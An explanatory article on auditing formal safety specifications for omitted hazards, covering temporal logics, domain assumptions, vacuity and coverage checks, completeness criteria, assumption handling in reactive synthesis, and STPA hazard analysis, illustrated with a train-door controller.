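# Auditing formal safety specifications for hazards their authors never wrote down

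## Formal safety specifications and how a hazard escapes them

A formal safety specification states, in mathematical logic, what a system must and must not do. Engineers write these specifications so that software can check a design or a running system against them, a check that can't be run on ordinary prose. The main users so far work on systems whose failure would be unacceptable, such as aircraft, spacecraft and railways.

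The check compares the system only with the specification, so the system can pass and still hurt someone if the authors left a danger out. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to harm under some surrounding conditions. An *omission* is a hazard that no part of the specification forbids. Auditing a specification means looking for its omissions, preferably before an accident reveals them.

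Take a controller that opens and closes the passenger doors of a train, and suppose its authors gave it a single rule:

G(moving → ¬open)

In words, the rule is that at every moment, if the train is moving, the doors are not open. The rule is reasonable, but a train can follow it and still hurt passengers in many ways. Understanding how takes a little logic and more care about what the logical symbols refer to.

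### Traces, labels and temporal logic

A *trace* is the sequence of states that one run of a system passes through. Each state of a real train includes its speed, its position, the temperature of its brakes and the people leaning on its doors. The logic has access to almost none of this. It works on *labels*, which are true-or-false facts about a state (logicians call them atomic propositions), and the door rule uses two of them, "moving" and "open". A train that stands at a platform, opens its doors, closes them and leaves produces the trace

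{ }, {open}, { }, {moving}, {moving}, …

where each pair of braces holds the labels that are true in that state.

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a language for describing traces. Computer scientists introduced it to specify and verify programs, and roboticists later took it up for motion plans, as Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, recount. To the ordinary connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "if … then") it adds operators for time:

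- G p, "always": p holds now and in every later state.
- F p, "eventually": p holds now or in some later state.
- X p, "next": p holds in the next state.
- p U q, "until": q holds at some point, and p holds in every state before that.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first state, and a system satisfies the formula if all its possible traces do. The arrow confuses beginners. "If p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so the door rule places no constraint on the doors while the train stands still.

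LTL treats time as a series of steps and each label as true or false, so it applies to a physical machine only after someone has divided the machine's behaviour into steps. Signal temporal logic (STL) works directly on real-valued signals and attaches time limits to its operators. Sogokon and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that must always stay at least d metres from an obstacle, written G[0,∞)(distance ≥ d). F[0,T] target means that the system reaches its target within T units of time. An STL version of the door rule could set thresholds for speed and for the width of the gap between the doors, and someone would have to choose both numbers.

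### Two meanings of "safety"

In computer science, a *safety property* informally stipulates that some "bad thing" does not happen while a program runs, as *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) puts it. The bad thing need not involve injury. *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) gives the exact definition, which treats a property as a set L of infinite traces. L is a safety property if every trace outside L has a finite beginning, called a *bad prefix*, that no continuation can turn into a trace in L. For the door rule, a bad prefix ends at the first state in which "moving" and "open" are both true. Nothing the train does later can undo the violation, so a program monitoring the run can raise an alarm at that state.

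The formula G(request → F open) means that every press of the door button is eventually followed by the door opening. An hour's wait does not violate the formula, because the door may still open. Properties like this, where a good outcome always remains possible, are called *liveness* properties.

Engineers use the word "safety" differently. Fairley, Pyster and Squires, in *System Safety*, define safety in its most general sense as freedom from harm. Leveson, in *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, defines it as the absence of losses, including death, injury, property damage, pollution and a failed mission. A safety property in the formal sense may therefore have nothing to do with harm, and a property that prevents harm may not be a formal safety property. "The destination display never shows two languages at once" is a safety property that protects nobody, while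 "After a fire alarm the doors eventually open" is a liveness property on which lives depend. Adding a ten-second deadline makes the second a safety property, because ten seconds of closed doors are enough to show a violation. Sogokon and colleagues list other requirements that industry treats as safety-critical and that go beyond avoiding a forbidden state, such as stability and the absence of oscillations. Their example is an oil-well drill whose pipes are damaged when the bit repeatedly sticks and slips. So when a vendor proves "the safety property" of a door controller, a customer who hears "the doors are safe" may think the vendor has proved that the doors will not cause harm.

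### What must be true besides the specification

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out the relation between a formula and the harm it should prevent in the 1990s. They had found, as Zave later recalled, that they could not write meaningful specifications until they understood what requirements were about. Their answer was that requirements concern the environment, the part of the world around the machine, and nothing else. The scheme has three parts, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* takes from their 1997 paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering":

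- A *requirement* (R) is a condition that the customer wants the machine to bring about in the world.
- A *domain assumption* (E, for environment) is a claim about how the world behaves whatever the machine does.
- A *specification* (S) is a condition that an engineer can implement directly and that supports the requirement.

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) relates domain assumptions E, a specification S and a requirement R as E, S ⊢ R, which means that one can deduce R from E and S without further knowledge of the world.

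A specification usually cannot state the customer's requirement directly, because the machine has no access to what the customer cares about. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of a zoo turnstile. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying. The controller can sense a coin and a push on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier, but it cannot sense a person entering. The specification therefore cannot mention entering, and it satisfies the requirement only if certain facts about the turnstile hold: a visitor cannot enter without first pushing, pushes and entries alternate, and a locked barrier does not yield to a push. If a child can crawl underneath, the zoo will lose money even though the software still meets its specification.

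For the train, the requirement might be that no passenger falls out while the train is moving. The controller only reads a wheel sensor and drives a door motor, so it cannot directly detect a fall or even motion. Showing that it meets the requirement therefore depends on assuming that the wheels turn whenever the train moves, that the sensor detects the turning, that a door registered as closed leaves no gap wide enough for a person, and that the train does not pull away while a door is still closing.

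The formula G(moving → ¬open) can mean two things, depending on what "moving" refers to. If "moving" refers to the train, the formula is close to the requirement. If it refers to the sensor reading, the formula is part of the specification, and only the assumptions connect it to the train. Zave and Jackson use the term *designation* for the informal description that ties a formal term to the world. Calculation within the logic cannot show whether a designation is right.

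There is little hope of listing every assumption. Jackson points out that any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions, because nobody has made the world behave like a formal system, as hardware designers have taken great care to do with computers.

### Four escape routes

**No formula forbids the hazard.** Suppose the controller never opens the doors, so the train stops at the platform and leaves with everyone still inside. Every trace satisfies the door rule, more dependably than the traces of a useful controller do. The hard part is thinking of this hazard, because the existing labels can already describe it (the train stands still and the doors stay shut) and an author who thought of it could write another formula within a minute.

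**No label describes the hazard.** Suppose a train stops on a bridge and opens its doors above the river. If the only labels are "moving" and "open", this state is {open}, the same as a train with open doors at a platform, so no formula over those labels can forbid one and allow the other. Distinguishing them requires a new label, such as "at platform", and probably a new sensor. The choice of logic can also make a hazard impossible to express. LTL describes single traces, and Sogokon and colleagues note that it cannot express that something is always *possible*, for instance that a passenger could get the door open at any time, whether or not anyone ever tries.

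A hazard can escape a specification when a domain assumption fails. On a wet rail, a braked wheel can lock and slide. The train is still travelling, but the sensor detects no rotation, so the label "moving" becomes false and the controller opens the doors. The recorded trace still satisfies the formula in every state. *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis* (Atlee, Berry and colleagues, 2020) describes the same kind of failure in a 1993 Lufthansa landing. The specification made reverse thrust depend on pulses from the wheels, assuming that an aircraft moves along the runway exactly when its wheels turn, which is false when the aircraft aquaplanes.

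Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* gives the example of a car whose handbrake should release itself when the driver wants to start. The driver starts by pressing the accelerator, which raises the engine speed, so the software releases the brake when the engine speed rises. Each step of the logic is valid, but the specification assumes that only the accelerator raises the engine speed. The air conditioning raises it too, and can therefore release the brake when nobody is pressing the pedal. Van Lamsweerde's remedy is to negate each assumption and ask what in the world could make the negation true. This method is systematic, but it still needs a person who knows that air conditioning affects engine speed, and it works only on assumptions that somebody has written down.

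**The formula means something other than its author intended.** Without the G, "moving → ¬open" constrains only the first state of the trace. If every run begins with the train at rest, they all satisfy the formula, whatever the doors do later. This is *vacuous satisfaction*, where a formula holds but part of it has no effect on the result, and software can often detect it. Other mistakes are less apparent. For example, an author may read the arrow as running both ways and believe that the rule also requires the doors to be open when the train is stopped.

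Hazards are especially likely to escape a formal specification when its rules were first written in natural language. Sogokon and colleagues describe a project that formalised three short passages of the British Rules of the Air, a text of some 15,000 words, for an unmanned aircraft. One passage tells each pilot to turn right when two aircraft approach head-on "and there is danger of collision", so somebody had to decide what counts as danger. Another team had the same problem with a German traffic rule against "endangering" other road users while overtaking. The company Mobileye gave the duty of reasonable care an exact mathematical form for self-driving cars, and critics objected that its rules keep the car from *causing* accidents, which is a weaker requirement than avoiding them. Mobileye's choice is defensible, but its proof does not show that the car will have no accidents.

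### Why more enforcement does not help

Engineers can enforce a formula in several ways. A *proof* shows that every trace of a mathematical model of the system satisfies it. A *runtime monitor* watches the labels during a real run and raises an alarm at a violation. A *shield* blocks or replaces an action that would break the formula. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022), in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, observe that the techniques for showing a system trustworthy, including testing, all need a specification.

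These layers catch different faults. A monitor does not depend on the accuracy of the model, and a shield can restrain an unverified controller. But all three layers fail when the specification omits something. When the train stops on the bridge, the proof remains valid, the monitor raises no alarm and the shield allows the "open" command, because all three evaluate the same formula over the same two labels. When the wheel slides, the monitor and the shield read the same misleading sensor, and the proof's model most likely contains the same false assumption.

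Rozier's *Specification* recommends using one set of LTL formulas from early design through to monitoring of the finished system. This is a sensible way to save work, but it also carries any early omission through to operation. The paper repeats the old warning "garbage in, garbage out" and reports how long the inputs took to prepare. For one automated air-traffic control system, people spent over 100 hours preparing the formulas and the model, and the model checker needed less than 10 hours. A later study of a larger version took over 1,000 person-hours of preparation, followed by 1,620 automated checks of about five minutes each. These figures don't separate time spent on the formulas from time spent on the model, but they show that preparing the inputs was the bottleneck.

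### Proof as a condition for accepting AI systems

Formal specifications have also been proposed for AI, not only for systems like train doors. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper whose signatories include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to supply a quantitative guarantee of safety, ideally a formal proof. The guarantee has three ingredients: a world model, which describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The paper uses "safety" in the broad sense, which a footnote distinguishes from the formal-methods sense. It also grades specifications by how much safety each kind would bring if it worked. Level 0 means there is no specification. At level 3, where the door rule belongs, people write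 formulas by hand for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise. Level 5 specifications consist of parts that an AI composes and humans audit, and level 6 specifications cover comprehensive properties at great effort. Only a level 7 specification excludes omissions by definition, because it completely encodes everything humans might want in all contexts.

The proposal deals more fully with false assumptions than with missing hazards. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system that provably meets its specification in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error rate of one in a thousand over a thousand steps, that is about 37 per cent. This bound does not account for harms that the specification omits. The world model may omit them too, since Dalrymple and colleagues only require it to cover the future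 effects *relevant to the safety specification*. They acknowledge that adequate specifications are hard to write, and suggest using several at once, or having AI systems propose new ones, criticise drafts and find cases on which two candidates disagree. Comparing two candidates will not reveal a hazard that both omit.

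## What logic alone can show about missing requirements

Some checks for omissions require no knowledge of trains or any other machine. Software can run most of them on the formulas alone, or on the formulas and a model of the system, and they find real gaps. They also have provable limits, the simplest of which concerns the labels.

### Facts that have no label

No LTL formula can separate two runs with identical labels, and the train on the bridge is one example. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) gives the standard definition of when a trace satisfies a formula. A formula that consists of a single label is true at a position if the set of labels at that position contains it. Each operator then defines the truth of a larger formula from the truth of smaller ones. The definition never refers to the state behind the labels. Two runs with identical labels therefore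 agree on every single-label formula, so they also agree on every formula that adds one operator to those, and so on for formulas of any length.

With n labels, a specification can distinguish at most 2ⁿ kinds of state, so "moving" and "open" give four. These two labels can't distinguish a train stopped on a bridge from one stopped at a platform, so a rule that keeps the doors shut on the bridge would also keep them shut at platforms.

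A missing label does no harm if some existing label always accompanies the missing fact. For example, if trains stop on the bridge only after an emergency brake, and "emergency brake" is a label, a formula can require the doors to stay shut after emergency braking. But this relies on the domain assumption that trains never stop on the bridge without emergency braking first, which could be false.

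### Requirements that compare several runs

Some requirements can't be expressed in LTL even with better labels. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a program that holds a secret bit h and must not reveal it. One version of the program outputs 0, 1 or h, choosing arbitrarily. An observer who sees a 1 cannot deduce the secret, because a 1 was possible whatever h was. Another version always outputs h, which reveals the secret. Every run of the leaky version is also a possible run of the safe one, so any LTL formula that holds for all runs of the safe version must also hold for all runs of the leaky one. Therefore, no LTL formula or set of formulas can accept the safe version and reject the leaky one.

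A system with the set of traces T satisfies a trace property P if T ⊆ P, so one can check each run separately. Clarkson and Schneider define a *hyperproperty* as a set H of *sets* of traces, which the system satisfies if T ∈ H, so the result can depend on the whole set of runs. Secrecy is the usual example, but performance guarantees can be hyperproperties too. Requiring the mean response time within each run to be under a second is a trace property, but requiring the mean over all runs to be under a second is a hyperproperty, which a system can satisfy even if a few rare runs are very slow.

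The logic HyperLTL adds quantifiers over traces to LTL, so that authors can write such requirements down. With h for a secret input, l for a public input and o for a public output, one version of secrecy reads

∀π. ∃π′. G(¬h_π′ ∧ (l_π ↔ l_π′) ∧ (o_π ↔ o_π′))

For every run π there must be a run π′ that looks the same to an outsider and in which the secret input is always false. The outsider can then never rule out that the secret input stayed false.

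This expressive power makes checking harder. Software can still check a finite model against any HyperLTL formula, but each switch between "for all" and "there exists" exponentially increases the computation required, as Finkbeiner explains. Consistency is even harder to check. A program can always determine whether any system could satisfy a set of LTL requirements. For HyperLTL formulas of the ∀∃ form used above, the question is undecidable in general, so an author who moves to the richer logic is no longer guaranteed an answer from this basic check.

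### Vacuity: change the formula

A model checker is a program that explores every run of a model and either confirms a formula or returns a run that breaks it. When it confirms a formula, it doesn't show why the formula holds, and the reason may be trivial. Vacuity detection looks for such cases by running the model checker again on an altered formula.

Take G(request → F grant), which requires a grant at some point after every request. Replace one part of it by a constant, choosing the constant that makes the formula harder to satisfy:

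| Replacement | Formula to check | Meaning if the model satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| "F grant" becomes false | G ¬request | No request ever occurs |
| "request" becomes true | G F grant | Grants keep coming whether or not anyone asks |

If an altered formula holds, the part that was replaced had no effect. *Analysing Sanity of Requirements for Avionics Systems* (Barnat, Bauch and colleagues, 2015) says a part has no effect only if the result stays the same whatever replaces it. Here it is enough to try the constant false, because any formula put in place of "F grant" is at least as easy to satisfy as false.

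The two warnings call for different responses. If no request ever occurs, the model probably contains a mistake, such as a misspelt label or a button that nobody in the model presses. If grants keep coming, there may be nothing wrong. For example, a train that opens its doors at every stop satisfies G F open whether or not anyone presses the door button. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, reports that users of model checkers do not regard every vacuity found in real projects as a problem, and that some definitions of vacuity need slow algorithms to detect it. Certora's program verifier includes a vacuity check in its basic setting, and its documentation, *Rule Sanity Checks*, advises users to start there because the advanced setting also flags correct rules.

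Replacing "moving" with true in the door rule, G(moving → ¬open), gives G ¬open, "the doors never open". The controller that carries its passengers past every platform with the doors shut satisfies this formula, so the check produces a warning, and an engineer who follows it up will probably add the missing requirement. But the warning depends on the controller. If the doors open at one station out of twenty, G ¬open is false and the check produces no warning, even though the specification is just as incomplete.

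The same idea works before anyone has built a model. Barnat and colleagues consider two requirements on a signal a: whenever a is active, it must be active in the next step, G(a → X a), and whenever a is active, it must be inactive in the next step, G(a → X ¬a). These pass a consistency check, although they look contradictory, because a system in which a never becomes active satisfies both. Adding a requirement that the triggering condition can occur, here that at least one run activates a, makes the set inconsistent, and the tool reports which formulas conflict.

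### Coverage: change the system

Coverage analysis leaves the formulas alone and alters the model. If a change breaks no formula, the specification places no constraint on whatever changed.

A train service with four states is enough to show this. The train stands at the platform with closed doors, { }, opens them, {open}, closes them, { }, travels, {moving}, and arrives at the platform again. Each state has two labels, "open" and "moving", so there are eight true-or-false values to flip. Only two flips break the door rule, either by opening the doors while the train travels or by moving the train while the doors are open. One of the other six sets "open" to false in the second state, so the doors never open, which directly reveals the missing requirement. Another has the doors already open in the first state, which is probably harmless. A person has to review all six to decide which ones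 reveal a missing requirement.

Testing changes one at a time means repeating the verification for each change. Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, get similar information from one proof. Their tool works with Dafny, a language in which programmers write a specification beside the code and an automatic prover checks the code against it. The prover assumes that the specification is violated and derives a contradiction, and it can list the facts it used to do so. Any statement missing from the list could be replaced with any other, and the proof would still succeed.

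One example is a binary search, a method for finding a number in a sorted list. The specification consists only of Dafny's built-in rule that a program must not read beyond the ends of a list, and the program passes. Coverage analysis shows that the proof did not depend on the lines that return the answer, so a program that always returned the wrong position would also pass. It also shows that the proof never used the stated condition that the list be sorted.

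In another example, a search function is specified to return a position strictly between two given positions, and a caller passes in 0 and 1. No whole number lies between them, so the specification is contradictory for this call, and a prover can derive anything from a contradiction. Dafny proves that a list containing only 42 and 43 has the entry 45, and by default it gives no warning. Coverage analysis shows that the proof never used the claim being proved, which is a sign of a vacuous proof. Tomb and Joshi found that the analysis increased verification time only modestly on a large body of industrial Dafny code.

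A high coverage score can overstate how complete a specification is. A statement counts as covered if at least one change to it could make the proof fail, even though other changes, including dangerous ones, may pass. The prover's list can also contain facts that the proof did not need, although Tomb and Joshi have not seen this cause trouble in practice. Finally, coverage is measured only on code that exists, so if nobody wrote code for smoke in the carriage, the omission will not show up as an uncovered line.

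### Measuring a set of requirements for completeness

Barnat and colleagues, from Masaryk University and the aerospace company Honeywell, tried to measure completeness from the requirements alone. Engineers sort their formulas into assumptions about the environment, required behaviour and forbidden behaviour. Their tool then takes the behaviour that the assumptions allow and estimates how much of it the other two groups describe. It also proposes simple new formulas that would increase that share.

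A requirements engineer tried the method on an aeroplane landing, using five labels: height zero, speed at most 200 mph, speed at most 100 mph, landing, and undercarriage down. The consistency check found two clashes among the required behaviours, and the engineer resolved one by dropping the requirement that the plane can eventually be taken out of service. Because a person chooses which requirement to drop, resolving a clash can itself create an omission. The remaining requirements covered 0 per cent of the behaviour the assumptions allowed.

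The tool's first suggestion was "the plane will never land", which raised coverage to 9.1 per cent. This would be an absurd requirement, but it showed that nothing in the set required a landing, and the engineer added never landing to the forbidden behaviour. The second suggestion, that at some point the plane flies faster than 200 mph without being in the process of landing, raised coverage to 39.4 per cent, and a third raised it to 54.9. Further suggestions barely increased coverage, so the engineer stopped. When Barnat and colleagues replaced the program that translates formulas into automata, the tool made the same three suggestions in the same order, but coverage was 12.9, 35.0 and 61.1 per cent. The percentages therefore depend partly on the software, although the ranking stayed the same in this case.

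All the suggestions were random combinations of the five existing labels, so they could include a requirement that the plane should land, but nothing about fuel, wind or other aircraft.

The published formulas also contain a hazard that the checks did not catch. One assumption states in English that the plane is on the ground only if its speed is at most 200 mph. Its formula uses a double arrow, G(height = 0 ↔ speed ≤ 200), which also implies that every plane moving at 200 mph or less is on the ground. A requirement adds that the undercarriage must be up whenever the speed exceeds 200 mph. Together, the two formulas require the wheels to stay up until the plane has touched down, which any pilot would object to at once. The tool checked assumptions and requirements separately, but checking this pair jointly would not have helped, since a belly landing satisfies both.

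Barnat and colleagues say that completeness checking cannot be fully automated. In their industrial trial they checked only consistency and redundancy, on four sets of formulas, one of which was a toy example. No set had more than ten formulas. All four sets were consistent, and two contained a formula that another formula in the set already implied. The slowest check took nearly 59 hours. Honeywell's engineers were mostly positive and reported that the corresponding stages of requirements work took 18 per cent less time on average.

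### Checklists distilled from accidents

A different approach starts from what authors of requirements have forgotten in the past. In 1991 Matthew Jaffe, Nancy Leveson and colleagues published 26 completeness criteria for software that controls physical processes, and Leveson (2000), in *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems*, reports that the list had since grown to nearly 60. They derived the criteria by going through each part of a control loop (sensors, controller, actuators and the process itself) with past accidents and incidents in mind. Most of the criteria apply to any controller and name no hazard. For the train doors, some of them lead to questions like these:

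- Every state needs a defined response to every possible input. What happens if a passenger presses the button at walking pace?
- Every state needs a defined response to silence. What happens if the speed sensor sends nothing for two seconds?
- The controller must not assume that the world stood still while it was switched off. Are the doors open or shut after a restart?
- Information expires. How old may a speed reading be before the controller has to discard it?
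- Most commands need a counterpart that undoes them. What cancels "open" if the train starts to roll before the doors have moved?

Software can check for some missing requirements. Suppose the requirements define two responses while the doors are shut: "button pressed and train stationary", which opens the doors, and "button not pressed", which leaves them shut. The criterion is that at least one of the conditions must always be true. Neither is true when someone presses the button in a moving train, so the requirements define no response for that case. Leveson built other criteria into a specification language, SpecTRM-RL, whose forms have a field for each kind of information. An author who leaves out the timing of an output has to state that it doesn't matter.

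Leveson tested the language on an altitude switch, a device that turns on another piece of equipment when an aircraft descends below 2,000 feet. Its inferred altitude starts as "unknown" and becomes "unknown" again if all altimeter signals stop for two seconds. Leveson writes that many accidents came from software that assumed the process had not changed while the computer was idle. The criteria also exposed a flaw in Leveson's first draft, which had merged two sets of operating modes that needed to be separate. Engineers have used the criteria as checklists for radar systems and for the Japanese module of the space station. They told Leveson's team that the criteria were very useful for finding important flaws but hard to apply as checklists. This favourable testimony doesn't include a count of the flaws that were missed.

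The criterion about silence comes close to exposing the hazard behind the wet-rail accident of the previous section. If the wheel sensor sends no pulses, the train may be standing still, the sensor may have failed, or a wheel may have locked and be sliding. The criterion requires the author to specify a response, and an author who knows about sliding wheels will choose well. But any response satisfies it, including "treat silence as standing still". Leveson makes the general point that specifying a response to every input does not guarantee that the authors have stated every assumption about the environment. One example she gives of application-specific knowledge is the conditions for firing reverse thrusters, which is what went wrong in the Lufthansa landing.

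At least one criterion can't be used without a list of hazards, because an engineer applying it must already know which outputs reduce a hazard and which increase one. Under this criterion, losing a single input should never block an output that reduces a hazard, but losing an input should block an output that increases one.

### Controllers that make their assumptions false

In *reactive synthesis*, software constructs a controller from a specification. Few controllers can cope with an environment that may do anything, so the specification usually has the form A → G, meaning that if the environment behaves as assumed (A), the system keeps its guarantees (G). This implication is also true when A is false, and the controller can often make A false. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a football coach who promises the owners a win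 if no player gets injured and then injures one in the last few minutes.

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example of this in a small game. Two robots share a maze with two rows of three cells. Walls separate the rows at the left and right ends, so the robots can change rows only in the middle column. They take turns to move by at most one cell, and cannot enter an occupied cell. Our robot starts at the lower right and must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners forever (G). The other robot starts at the lower left, and the specification assumes that it keeps visiting the lower left and upper right corners forever (A). Without that assumption the task is impossible, since the other robot could block the way by staying in the middle column.

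Our robot could sensibly wait until the other has passed through and then take its turn, but the synthesis tool slugs found a different solution. When the other robot has moved to the upper row, ours drives into the lower left corner and stays there. If the other robot does not set off at once, ours parks in the middle and blocks its way out. In both cases the other robot can no longer make its rounds. This makes A false and A → G true, so the controller is formally correct even though neither robot does its job.

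The repair is an additional condition called *non-conflictingness*: whatever has happened so far, the environment must still have a way to fulfil its assumptions. If L is the set of infinite runs that the controller allows, and pfx(L) is the set of their finite beginnings, the condition is

pfx(L) = pfx(L ∩ A)

so every beginning that can occur under the controller has some continuation in which A holds. Parking in the lower left corner fails the test, because no continuation lets the other robot return there. As with secrecy, this is not a trace property: whether a run is acceptable depends on which other runs branch off from it. Authors therefore cannot obtain the repair by rewriting A or G, and Majumdar and colleagues had to change the algorithm.

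Their algorithm applies to GR(1), a fragment of LTL in which assumptions and guarantees consist of safety properties and conditions that must hold infinitely often. The standard method computes the states from which the controller can win using three nested fixed-point loops, each of which repeats until its result stops changing. The new method uses four. With d nested loops and n states, the worst-case running time grows as n raised to a power, where the power is d/2 rounded up. Three and four loops both give n², so the repair does not change the order of growth, though the extra loop can still add time. The resulting controller finds the sensible solution to the maze.

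Non-conflictingness protects only those needs of the environment that someone has written down as assumptions. If a third robot had to recharge in one of the cells and the specification did not include this need, our robot could block that cell forever without violating non-conflictingness.

An older repair uses a strict reading of the implication in GR(1), under which the controller loses if it breaks a safety guarantee while the environment is still keeping its safety assumptions. In an example from Bloem and colleagues, a system receives requests and must grant each one in the next step. The environment is assumed to keep sending requests forever, but never to repeat one before it has received a grant. If the controller never grants anything, the environment cannot meet this assumption after its first request, because repeating the request breaks one part and sending no more requests breaks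 the other. The strict reading rules out this strategy. But if the guarantee is relaxed from "in the next step" to "eventually", the controller never breaks it at any particular step, and the strategy works again.

Assumptions can also fail without any help from the controller. Bloem and colleagues describe a flight-control system designed for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals. When too many planes arrive, A is false, and a controller built only to satisfy A → G may stop serving all of them. They propose that a good controller should be correct when A holds, do its best when A fails, keep trying when success is not assured, and help the environment to fulfil A. They judged that every method available in 2014 fell short on at least one of these goals. Some of the alternatives, as they and Majumdar and colleagues describe them, are:

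| Approach | Condition | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption compatibility | The environment can fulfil A whatever the controller does | Very demanding; the maze fails it, because our robot can block the other |
| Obliging games | The controller always leaves the environment a way to fulfil A, and has to win even if A fails | Harder to win than the non-conflicting version |
| Assume-admissible synthesis | The environment plays reasonably in pursuit of its own goal | Relies on a stronger assumption and requires solving two synthesis problems |
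| Robust synthesis | Small violations of A lead only to small violations of G | Prepares for the worst case, so the controller may do less than it could in a friendlier environment |

Software can even propose the assumptions. When no controller can satisfy a specification, *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) shows how to compute a condition on the environment that makes the task possible. Its example, simplified from a hardware design, has a "cancel" signal. Every request must eventually lead to a grant, but there must be no grant in the step after a cancel. An environment that always cancels makes this impossible. Assuming that nobody ever cancels solves the problem, but a controller built on that assumption ignores the cancel signal. If that signal were an emergency stop, the repaired specification would have disabled it. Chatterjee and colleagues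 prefer assumptions that restrict the environment as little as possible, such as that after a request, cancelling eventually pauses unless a grant has already come. In some cases there is no single weakest assumption, so someone who knows what the signals are for has to choose.

### The doors above the river

These checks are unlikely to find the train that opens its doors on a bridge. The door rule is consistent, and it isn't vacuous, because trains move and doors open. An engineer applying the completeness criteria can define a response to the button in every state, and "open the doors if the train is stationary" is a complete answer. Coverage analysis might find the hazard, because a model may distinguish states that the labels do not. If the model includes a stop on the bridge with closed doors, flipping "open" in that state breaks no formula, and a reviewer reading the list of such flips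 may notice the danger to passengers. But the reviewer has to pick it out among many harmless flips, and whoever put the bridge into the model had already identified part of the hazard.

Leveson considers absolute completeness out of reach, since "the only truly complete specification of something would be the thing itself". Engineers need requirements complete enough to exclude every implementation that the designers and customers would reject. For a safety-critical system, Leveson judges completeness against safety constraints that come from a hazard analysis, so engineers have to list the hazards before they can judge what the formulas leave out.

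## Deriving requirements from hazards with STPA

Hazard analysis starts with the losses that analysts want to prevent. They work out how the system could cause those losses, then turn the answers into rules. Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) suits formal specification well because its results are structured like formulas, stating that a controller must or must not give a certain command in a certain situation.

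### Methods that start from failures

Most older methods look for broken parts. Bell Laboratories developed *fault tree analysis* in 1961 for the Minuteman missile (Thomas, 2012, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*). The analyst starts with an unwanted event, such as a hot-water tank bursting, and works back to the failures that could cause it. The tank bursts if the relief valve fails to open and the gas stays on because the temperature device, the controller or the gas valve has failed. The finished tree shows which combinations of failures are enough to cause the event, and if the failure rates are known, the analyst can also calculate the probability that it will happen. In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), the analyst starts with the components, lists the ways each can fail, and traces the effects of one failure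 at a time.

Neither method is well suited to accidents in which every part works. When the train slides on a wet rail and opens its doors, the sensor and the controller both work as specified. Thomas notes that software does not wear out, so analysts often leave it out of a fault tree or put it in a single box labelled "software failure", which gives the programmers nothing to fix. Assigning a probability doesn't help much either, because engineers can correct a requirement they know is wrong, but they have no data for estimating the chance of an error they don't know about.

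The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from Washington State's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Every car parked on a ferry moves with its engine off, so the device disabled the rental cars, and the ferry service stopped until tow trucks had cleared the decks. The device was working as designed, whereas an FMEA would have examined what happens when it breaks.

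### The four steps

**Losses and hazards.** In STPA, stakeholders first name the losses they will not accept, and the analyst then lists the hazards that could lead to those losses. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping this list to about seven to ten entries, each describing a state of the whole system rather than a fault in one of its parts. They also advise against using the word "unsafe", because it obscures the condition the analyst should describe. "Brake failure" does not belong on the list because it is one possible cause of a hazard, and naming it this early makes other causes easy to overlook.

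Thomas works through a train-door controller. The losses are that someone falls out of the train, is hit by a closing door, or is trapped inside during an emergency. Three hazards lead to them:

- The doors close on a person in the doorway.
- The doors open when the train is not in a station or not aligned with a platform.
- Passengers or staff cannot get out in an emergency.

**Control structure.** Next, the analyst draws the system as a set of feedback loops. In each loop, a controller sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller also keeps a *process model*, its internal representation of the process's state. The door controller's process model includes whether the train is moving and whether the doorway is clear. A controller can also be a person or an organisation, and *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the method to neural networks trained by reinforcement learning.

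**Unsafe control actions.** The analyst then goes through every command and asks when it would lead to one of the hazards. An *unsafe control action* can take four forms. Thomas's entries for the "open" command include these:

| Form | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The doors stay shut during an evacuation | Passengers are trapped |
| Given | The doors open while the train is moving | Someone can fall out |
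| Mistimed | The doors open too late after an emergency begins | Passengers are trapped |
| Held for the wrong duration | The doors stop opening too soon in an emergency | Passengers are trapped |

Finally, the analyst looks for **causal scenarios**, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur. The controller might close the doors on a passenger because its picture of the doorway is outdated. A sensor may have failed, a signal may have arrived late, or the designers may never have provided a sensor. A scenario can also begin with a correct command that the doors don't carry out. The wet rail example belongs in this step. The unsafe control action is "open" while the train is moving, and one explanation is that the process model has the train standing still. An analyst who asks how that could happen might think of a locked wheel, but the method doesn't supply the answer.

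Thomas marks the case where the doors stay shut at an ordinary stop as not hazardous, because none of the three hazards covers it. The controller that carries its passengers past every platform therefore passes the analysis. Thomas suggests adding passenger inconvenience to the list if it matters. STPA thus depends on its first step much as a fault tree depends on its top event.

### Eight contexts for one command

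The third step originally relied on the analyst to think of the dangerous situations. Thomas replaced this with a procedure. An unsafe control action has four parts: a controller, a command, whether the controller gives or withholds it, and a *context*, a combination of values of the relevant variables. The variables come from the list of hazards. Software can then generate every combination, and engineers decide which ones are hazardous.

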